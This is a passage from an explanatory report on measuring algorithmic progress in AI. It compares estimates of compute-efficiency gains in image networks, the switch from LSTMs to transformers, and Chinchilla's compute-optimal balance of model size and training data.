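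A later comparison found much smaller gains. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a study of progress on mixed-integer problems from 2001 to 2020, which found a factor of about 50 from better algorithms and about 20 from hardware. The periods and problems differ, but the estimate evidently depends heavily on the test, even in a field with an unusually clean record. The paper also cites a survey of algorithms across computer science in which around half of the families had improved little or not at all. AlexNet's task, by contrast, attracted years of intense research.

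### The same accuracy in dollars

Training cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or cheaply as possible.

Stanford DAWN's full list of entries complicates the comparison. The $2,323 run, from October 2017, trained ResNet-152, a larger network than ResNet-50. The organisers also trained ResNet-152 that month on different rented hardware for $1,113, and measured from that run, the cost fell by a factor of 88 instead of 184. The $12.60 run trained ResNet-50 on Google's specialised TPU chips in September 2018, which Hernandez and Brown misdate to September 2017. By March 2020, when the competition closed, a team at Alibaba had cut the cost to $7.43.

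In Google's own entries, training ResNet-50 on a rented Cloud TPU cost $82.07 in March 2018 and $12.60 that September. The cost fell partly because training time dropped from 12.4 hours to 2.7, a factor of 4.5, and partly because the hourly price implied by the entries dropped from $6.59 to $4.60, a factor of 1.4. Even the speedup is not all algorithmic progress, because a program can also run faster by using more of the chip's capacity.

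An entry from the research lab fast.ai combines even more kinds of saving. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes an algorithmic gain from training at first on images of 128 by 128 pixels, which have about a third as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224. The team also used half-precision arithmetic, for which Nvidia's newest chips had special circuits, and rented spare cloud capacity at about a third of the standard price. DAWNBench recorded the run at $72.40 because its rules assumed standard prices.

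Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) found that the speed of the best entry on CIFAR10, a dataset of smaller images than ImageNet's, depended on a combination of software, hardware and changes to the training method. On ImageNet, some entries ran at as little as a tenth of their chips' peak speed, so costs could fall much further without any reduction in operations. The analysis also found that the choice of accuracy threshold was critical, because shortcuts that let entrants reach a lower threshold faster could prevent the network from ever reaching a higher one.

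### A regression instead of a threshold

To avoid relying on one threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single equation to more than a hundred published vision models. They extended the dataset that Thompson and colleagues had collected, so their result is not independent of the MIT regression. They excluded retrained versions of older models, because these might benefit from later software, and all models found by architecture search, including EfficientNet.

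Apart from random error, their equation is

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C represents compute and D represents data:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and the number of training images are both measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so for AlexNet the logarithms are zero. The equation then predicts an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual 63%. Because accuracy is the product of the two factors, it cannot exceed σ(D), however much compute a developer adds.

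The year terms represent better algorithms. One year adds as much to C (0.159) as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. These coefficients imply that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to resampled versions of the data and report a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4. At the ends of that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 or 1.4 a year. They assumed a constant rate of improvement and say that their data are not good enough to show whether the rate was constant.

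Their estimate implies progress nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, though the interval includes 16. The MIT regression falls in between, at about 11 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's low accuracy, which they think makes algorithmic progress look slower. But their equation gives 7.7 months for a threshold of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's score, so the choice of threshold can't explain much of the gap. They also suggest that older networks run better on modern software libraries, but this should matter little when researchers count operations, because a faster library doesn't change the count. More of the difference may come from comparing different sets of networks, but neither study tests this.

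Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit for progress among algorithms, compute and data. They moved from an older model to a newer one by updating the year, compute and data in every possible order, and averaged the improvement due to each. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a later pair of models, the shares are 25% for algorithms, 50% for compute and 25% for data. Overall, they attribute roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These shares are based on the fitted equation's predictions, not on experiments.

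Erdil and Besiroglu also distinguish algorithms that save compute from algorithms that save data, which reach the same accuracy with fewer distinct images. GoogLeNet's need for fewer epochs counts as saving compute under this definition, because it was still trained on the whole training set. More than three-quarters of the contribution from algorithms came from saving compute. They estimate that better algorithms multiply the effective amount of compute by 2.7 each year and the effective amount of data by 1.5. The interval for data runs from 0.6 to 3.8, so it is consistent with no progress. They had to constrain the data coefficients to keep them from taking unrealistic values.

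### Why a high threshold changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu used their equation to show how the fixed-score method would perform at different thresholds. They do not set out the calculation, but their coefficients come close to reproducing it. If s is the ceiling set by data, σ(D), and P is the accuracy to be reached, the logarithm of the compute needed falls each year by

[0.159 + 0.019 × s(1 − s)/(s − P)] / 0.154

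The last column of the table uses this formula with the ceiling for AlexNet's training set in 2018, which is 87%.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time published (months) | Halving time from the formula (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.5 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

When P is far below s, the second term is small and the halving time hardly changes. As P approaches the ceiling s, the compute needed grows without limit, so even a slight rise in s cuts it enormously. A year's progress in using data better might turn an impossible target into one that can be reached with a lot of compute, which is a huge gain when efficiency is measured in compute.

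The claim that the choice of threshold can change the measured rate tenfold therefore depends almost entirely on the 88% row. With these coefficients, the ceiling without extra images doesn't pass 88% until around 2023, after the study appeared. The rise also depends on the 0.019 coefficient, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If it were zero, the halving time would be about eight months at every threshold below the ceiling, and 88% would stay out of reach without more images. Recent results don't suggest that 88% is easy to reach without them. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a network trained from scratch on only the standard ImageNet training set, which it describes as well above earlier networks of comparable size and compute.

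The published halving time varies by a factor of only 1.4 across accuracy targets from 60% to 84%. Hernandez and Brown's two targets also lie in this range (ResNet-50's level is about 76% top-1 accuracy), which is consistent with the similar rates they found for both.

Extra compute does little when the target accuracy is close to the ceiling. Progress then has to come from more images or from methods that learn more from each image. According to the fitted equation, a hundred times as many images would raise the 2018 ceiling from 87% to about 90%. The power law behind the MIT projection does not include a ceiling.

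### Estimates since 2022

The nine-month estimate still appears to be the standard one for vision. *GATE* used the equivalent of a 2.5-fold gain per year in 2025, and Tadepalli cited Erdil and Besiroglu's work among the existing estimates in 2026. The research institute Epoch AI lists its work on the subject in *AI software progress*, and the entries from August 2025 to September 2026 include no new estimate for vision. Training methods for old networks have kept improving. Leavitt's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* reports recipes that train ResNet-50 on ImageNet up to seven times faster than standard baselines, though this is a company's claim about its own product and refers to speed rather than operations.

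Progress could be slower if research budgets levelled off. In an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, one commenter argued that estimates like theirs cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because researchers find better algorithms by using compute for experiments. Another replied that most of those experiments are small, so stopping only the largest runs would barely slow experimentation. Hernandez and Brown thought rising investment had probably been important to progress too. Private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so the halving times come from a period when research budgets were growing quickly.

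## From recurrent networks to transformers

Image networks became more efficient through a series of moderate improvements, but in language processing a single change of architecture may account for most of the gain. Until 2017, the leading systems for translating and predicting text were recurrent networks, mostly of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. The transformer seems to save a larger proportion of compute over an LSTM as training runs get larger, which makes it hard to use a single yearly rate of progress in a projection.

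### How the two architectures handle a sequence

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and calculates each new state from the previous state and the current token. An LSTM adds learned gates, which control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to store. Information from the first token has to pass through every later state, so linking two tokens that are 500 positions apart takes 500 steps, and the training signal has to travel back along the same path. Each step also has to wait for the previous one to finish, which leaves much of a modern chip idle, because these chips can perform thousands of operations at once. Training on many texts in parallel uses more of the chip, but the longer the texts are, the fewer fit in memory together.

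A transformer calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of every token in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all tokens at once, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V contain all the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. In a model that predicts the next token, later tokens get a weight of zero. Since this formula ignores word order, the transformer also adds a code for each token's position.

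In a transformer, any two words are a single step apart, however long the text, so it can learn from distant words much more easily than a recurrent network can. During training, the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can process every position at the same time, though the trained model still writes one token after another. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts take much more computation. If each token is represented by 512 numbers, an attention layer takes about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a text of 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for a text of 5,000.

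Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller transformer in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips. On English-to-German translation, it scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result, from an ensemble of several models, was 26.36 and took 23 times as much compute. On English-to-French translation, the smaller transformer did worse than earlier systems, but a larger one, trained with seven times the compute, beat them.

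The published total for the small model, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, equals eight chips running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion operations per second each. That is close to a P100's maximum speed, so the total seems to count what the chips could have done in that time rather than the operations the network performed. If the totals for older systems were calculated the same way, part of the transformer's apparent reduction in computation could come from using the chips more fully.

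Hernandez and Brown reported a 61-fold efficiency gain in translation between Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014, and the transformer. This implies that the compute needed to match Seq2Seq halved every six months, compared with every 16 months for matching AlexNet's accuracy. They also found a ninefold gain over GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, in a single year. Each translation figure compares only two systems, so it would be inflated if the older one was badly tuned.

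### A yearly rate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a rate from many systems instead. They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from a standard scaling law and let the effective size of the model and of its training data grow with time:

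L = E + A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

- L is the loss per token, and E is the part of it that no model can remove.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- A and B set the size of the errors due to a limited model and limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year.
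- a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data.

If a were 0.5, a model would perform like one from the year before with 1.65 (e^0.5) times as many parameters. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

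They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. In most versions they set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and found that this made little difference to the halving time.

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at a given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho revisits the estimate and accepts that this is a serious weakness. Ho reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. With updated data, the central estimate is still about 3 times a year, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 64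 times.

Even so, Ho and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in language models to added compute. They calculated that algorithms contributed the equivalent of 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. Using Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image networks, they also attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to larger models and datasets. The share was 67% between a recurrent network from 2012 and a transformer from 2018, and 87% between that transformer and Gopher, a large model from 2021. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress didn't fall after 2018, so they think the share rose because developers increased compute faster.

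The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones. They estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. However, their equation gives every transformer the same 4.6% reduction in loss, which limited how much the estimated advantage could grow with scale. It rose only from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵.

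### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual changes that might together account for the factor of 22,000. They include Neil Thompson, who also worked on the MIT projection and on the estimate by Ho and colleagues. They first published their results in November 2025 and have since revised them.

They used ablation, which means undoing one improvement and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain, a 1.87-fold reduction in compute, came from normalising the values before each block of the network rather than after it. AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold reduction compared with a simpler method. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold reduction, and a newer activation function (the step that makes a layer's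 output nonlinear) gave a 1.17-fold reduction. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

To see how the later changes combine, Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them at once, which gave roughly the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare undoing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because its other parts suit a different engine, and the test would then exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

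Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other studies for three changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

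### Two architectures with different slopes

The missing factor could be due to the transformer's advantage growing with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters respectively, and fitted a power law to the best results of each type:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer of 2017: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

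C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093, close enough to 0.089 that they treat the changes since 2017 as equally useful at every scale.

With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 2017 transformer reaches a loss 2.82 above the minimum (74.9 × 10^(−1.424)). An LSTM needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the same loss, or 14 times as much compute. This figure comes from solving 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 2.82 for the LSTM's compute C, which gives (39.7/2.82)^(1/0.067). The table repeats this calculation for larger budgets.

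| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's loss above the minimum | LSTM's loss above the minimum | Compute for an LSTM to match the transformer | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.53 | 2.12 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130× |
| 10²³ | 0.67 | 1.14 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2,700× |

The advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, even if nothing new is invented after the transformer.

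The gain also depends on which model sets the target. The table shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. A transformer needs about 7 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about 390 times less to match one trained with 10²³ FLOP. These savings are smaller than the table's because an LSTM reaches a worse loss than a transformer with the same compute, and the two curves are closer together at that loss.

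### The reconstruction at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that level, the formulas above give the transformer an advantage of about 1,400 times, close to the 1,309 they report. They split this into a factor of 352 for the change from LSTMs to transformers as developers first trained them, and a factor of 3.7 for a later rebalancing of model size and data. The remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from the borrowed estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which brings the total to 3,360.

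On a logarithmic scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of this total (log 352/log 3,360). The exact share depends on the assumption that developers before 2022 balanced model size and training data badly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that, for many models, nobody knows whether they did.

They put the remaining gap to the earlier estimate at a factor of 6.5 and suggest that better data, better tokenisers or many small improvements could explain it. But the earlier estimate of 22,000 covers the years from 2014, while their reconstruction starts in 2012. The yearly gain they attribute to Ho and colleagues, 2.83-fold, would compound to about 93,000 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, making the gap 28-fold. The yearly rates are a fairer comparison, at 2.1 for the reconstruction and 2.83 for the earlier estimate.

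The extrapolation is the weakest part of the reconstruction. All the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. The margins of error on the fitted exponents, 0.001 or less, reflect only scatter around the line. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The change from LSTMs to transformers and the rebalancing made up most of the gain across that range.

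Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates for both architectures and checked that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. But they trained the LSTMs on stretches of only 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the transformers, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. On the other hand, 128 tokens is far too short to show what a transformer gains from long contexts.

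Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies that found little difference in scaling between architectures, and one on speech data in which transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs. They estimate a 77-fold advantage for transformers at the scale of 2017. They call this slightly larger than the 60-fold gain found by Ho and colleagues, but the March 2024 version of that study gives a 7.2-fold gain. The 60 may come from Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold result for translation, which that version also quotes.

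### Better data as a rival explanation

Anson Ho finds it plausible that gains depend on scale, but is wary of relying on one study that extrapolates so far. He also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than a scale-dependent architecture. His own best guess for all software progress, including training after the main run, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. This is well above the 2.23 times a year in the version of the Gundlach study that he discusses. (The revision to 2.1 looks small, but over eleven years it roughly halves the total.)

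Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best argument that most of the progress came from better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, and now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, that suits the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data. Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of scaling up, but sees signs that algorithms have started to contribute more again, including a new optimiser and bigger changes to architecture in models from DeepSeek and Google.

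The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues couldn't have detected a gain from better data, because every model was trained and tested on the same collection of web text. The estimate by Ho and colleagues includes the effect of better data but cannot separate it from that of better algorithms.

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that varied both training recipes and data. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable across datasets, they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the recipes were for transformers,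 so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs.

Replacing both the recipe and the data of 2019 with those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total. That is only a third of the 44 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement contribute to test scores almost independently, but the compute savings apparently do not multiply.

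Their yearly rate is about half that of Ho and colleagues, and they offer scale as one reason. Some recipe changes keep large training runs from breaking down but save no compute in small runs that would have worked anyway. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. If so, the relative contributions of data and recipes could be quite different at the frontier. Both this experiment and the ablations suggest that, at small scale, changes to the transformer since its introduction have saved rather little compute.

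Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both are well above twofold.

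### What a projection would have to include

According to Forethought's account of the earlier version of the Gundlach study, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the transformer. A projection that includes a yearly efficiency gain therefore also has to specify the amount of compute at which the gain applies.

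Ignoring this can cause large errors. In the worked example, applying the transformer's 14-fold advantage measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP to a run of 10²³ FLOP would overestimate the compute needed by a factor of about 200.

A change of slope also changes how many times more compute the next improvement takes, whereas a constant yearly saving does not. On the fitted LSTM curve, halving the loss above the minimum takes 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much compute. On the 2017 transformer curve, it takes about 2,400 times as much. A forecaster who had only LSTM results would have projected far too steep a rise in compute, even after correctly measuring the compute needed for every loss that LSTMs had reached.

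In the MIT projection, Thompson and colleagues raised the concern that better algorithms might mainly reduce costs behind the cutting edge. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the switch to transformers instead helped most at the largest scale. Their evidence comes from language models, though, and does not show that the slope for ImageNet changed in the same way.

Small developers gained less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms became only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, while Moore's law would improve hardware 32-fold in ten years. In practice, the difference is smaller for a developer with a constant annual budget, because cheaper chips buy more compute, which increases the advantage of using a transformer.

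The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, as training budgets grow, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, assuming that gain really is constant. Developers switched to transformers years ago, so the 63% figure is a poor guide to how much cheaper their next model will be than their last.

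It is harder to say whether future gains will be smaller. If compute stopped growing, developers would lose the part of the gain that comes from scale. But new methods that are useless in small experiments may become worthwhile with larger compute budgets, and past rates of improvement give little indication of how many such methods there are.

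## Compute-optimal training and the Chinchilla result

Developers can save compute without a new architecture by better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. After 2020, the builders of the largest language models put most of each increase in compute into size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) showed that this wasted much of the compute. It presented Chinchilla, a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind with a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, which DeepMind had built the year before. Chinchilla learned from almost five times as much text and did better on nearly every test for about the same compute. The better balance cuts the compute needed to match Gopher by a factor of between 2 and 3.4, but a developer can make this saving only once.

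### Spending a budget on size or on data

For each token, a transformer uses each of its N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass takes about another 4N, so the usual approximation for training on D tokens is 6ND operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this approximation for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A more detailed count by Hoffmann and colleagues came within 10% of it for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

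A compute budget fixes the product of the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, but not how it is split between them. With 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer can train 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or a trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A model that is too small cannot represent everything in the text, while one that is too large for its budget is trained on too little text to learn well.

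Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the training compute, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

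OpenAI's next large model was close to this rule. For the 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 took, Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the amount of data gives about 280 billion tokens, which leaves enough compute for about 190 billion parameters. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. (OpenAI used the same 300 billion tokens for its smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters.)

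Other developers kept the amount of training text about the same and made their models larger. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, traces the growth in model size from BERT, which has 345 million parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG is more than 1,500 times as large as BERT.

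Kaplan and colleagues warned that their formulas would contradict each other at large scale. Under their rule, training data grew so slowly with compute that, beyond some budget, the loss predicted from compute would be lower than the loss achievable with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and called that point many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, Gopher was trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

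### Three estimates of the best balance

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training tokens for a given compute budget.

For the first method, the researchers trained each size of model four times, varying the length of training by a factor of 16. They recorded which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted a power law to the sizes of those models. For the second, they trained models of many sizes with each of nine fixed amounts of compute, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each amount, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size to find the size with the lowest loss. For the third, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

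| Estimate | Growth in size for 10× compute | Growth in data for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Formula for loss | 2.9× | 3.5× |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4× | 1.9× |

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Ho and colleagues later added yearly progress to a law of this form. As in their version, E is the loss that no model can remove, and the size and data terms are the extra loss due to a limited model and limited data.

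The best balance follows from a short calculation. If the budget is C, then D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is proportional to what 1% more parameters would take off the loss, and the right side to what 1% more data would take off. If one side is larger, the developer should move compute towards it. Solving for N and D gives

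N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, both exponents are close to one half, so size and data should grow at about the same rate.

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so one per cent more text would have lowered its loss about four times as much as one per cent more parameters.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

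The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. By the 6ND approximation, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³. More exact counts put Gopher at about 6 × 10²³, so the two budgets were roughly equal.

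| Test | Gopher (280 billion parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

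Chinchilla scored higher on MMLU than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. It did worse than Gopher on four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing on all but one of the common-sense tests given to both, although Megatron-Turing had used nearly 50% more compute.

Some of Chinchilla's lead had other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to AdamW, adjusted the tokeniser and the mix of training text, and stored the parameters at higher precision during training. On a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and the higher precision together gave clearly better results than Gopher's set-up. Chinchilla was trained on far more text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the tests that measure loss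 on ordinary text.

A smaller DeepMind experiment better isolates the effect of the balance between model size and training data. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, DeepMind trained one model of about the size Kaplan's rule gives, 4.7 billion parameters, and one of about the size its own first method gives, 2.8 billion. The two had the same depth-to-width ratio and training settings, and the smaller model reached a lower loss. But Gopher and Chinchilla are the only comparable pair at large scale, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once.

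### The saving in compute

Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models at the same compute budget and did not calculate how much less compute would have matched Gopher, but their formula can be used to estimate it. For Gopher, the size term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.052, and the data term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.251. Adding E gives a loss of 1.993. Most of the loss above E comes from training on too little text.

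A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, has a size term of 0.105 and a data term of 0.198, which add up to 0.303, the same as for Gopher. Training it takes about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 3.4 times less than the 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher.

The 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to rebalancing is close to this partly by chance. It applies to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Under their version of the rule, that developer would train a 50-billion-parameter model on 43 billion tokens, which is about one token per parameter, as for Gopher. At Gopher's budget, the same assumptions give 720 billion parameters, 115 billion tokens and a 13-fold gain. DeepMind did not make Gopher nearly that large relative to its data, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three times as much text as this version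 of the rule implies.

The constants in the formula are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper, by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. They left out five outliers with very little data per parameter and fitted the formula again:

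L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This fits the recovered points far better than the published version, and Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the value being minimized so small that the fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Stopping early also explains the published confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating model size to compute. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

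The original formula conflicts with Chinchilla's own design. It implies that about 70 tokens per parameter would have been best at that budget, while the refitted formula gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. The refit therefore supports the advice DeepMind followed but gives a smaller saving.

| Constants | Model that matches Gopher at 20 tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Saving |
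|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 35 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.4× |
| Published, before rounding | 38 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.9× |
| Refitted | 46 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.0× |

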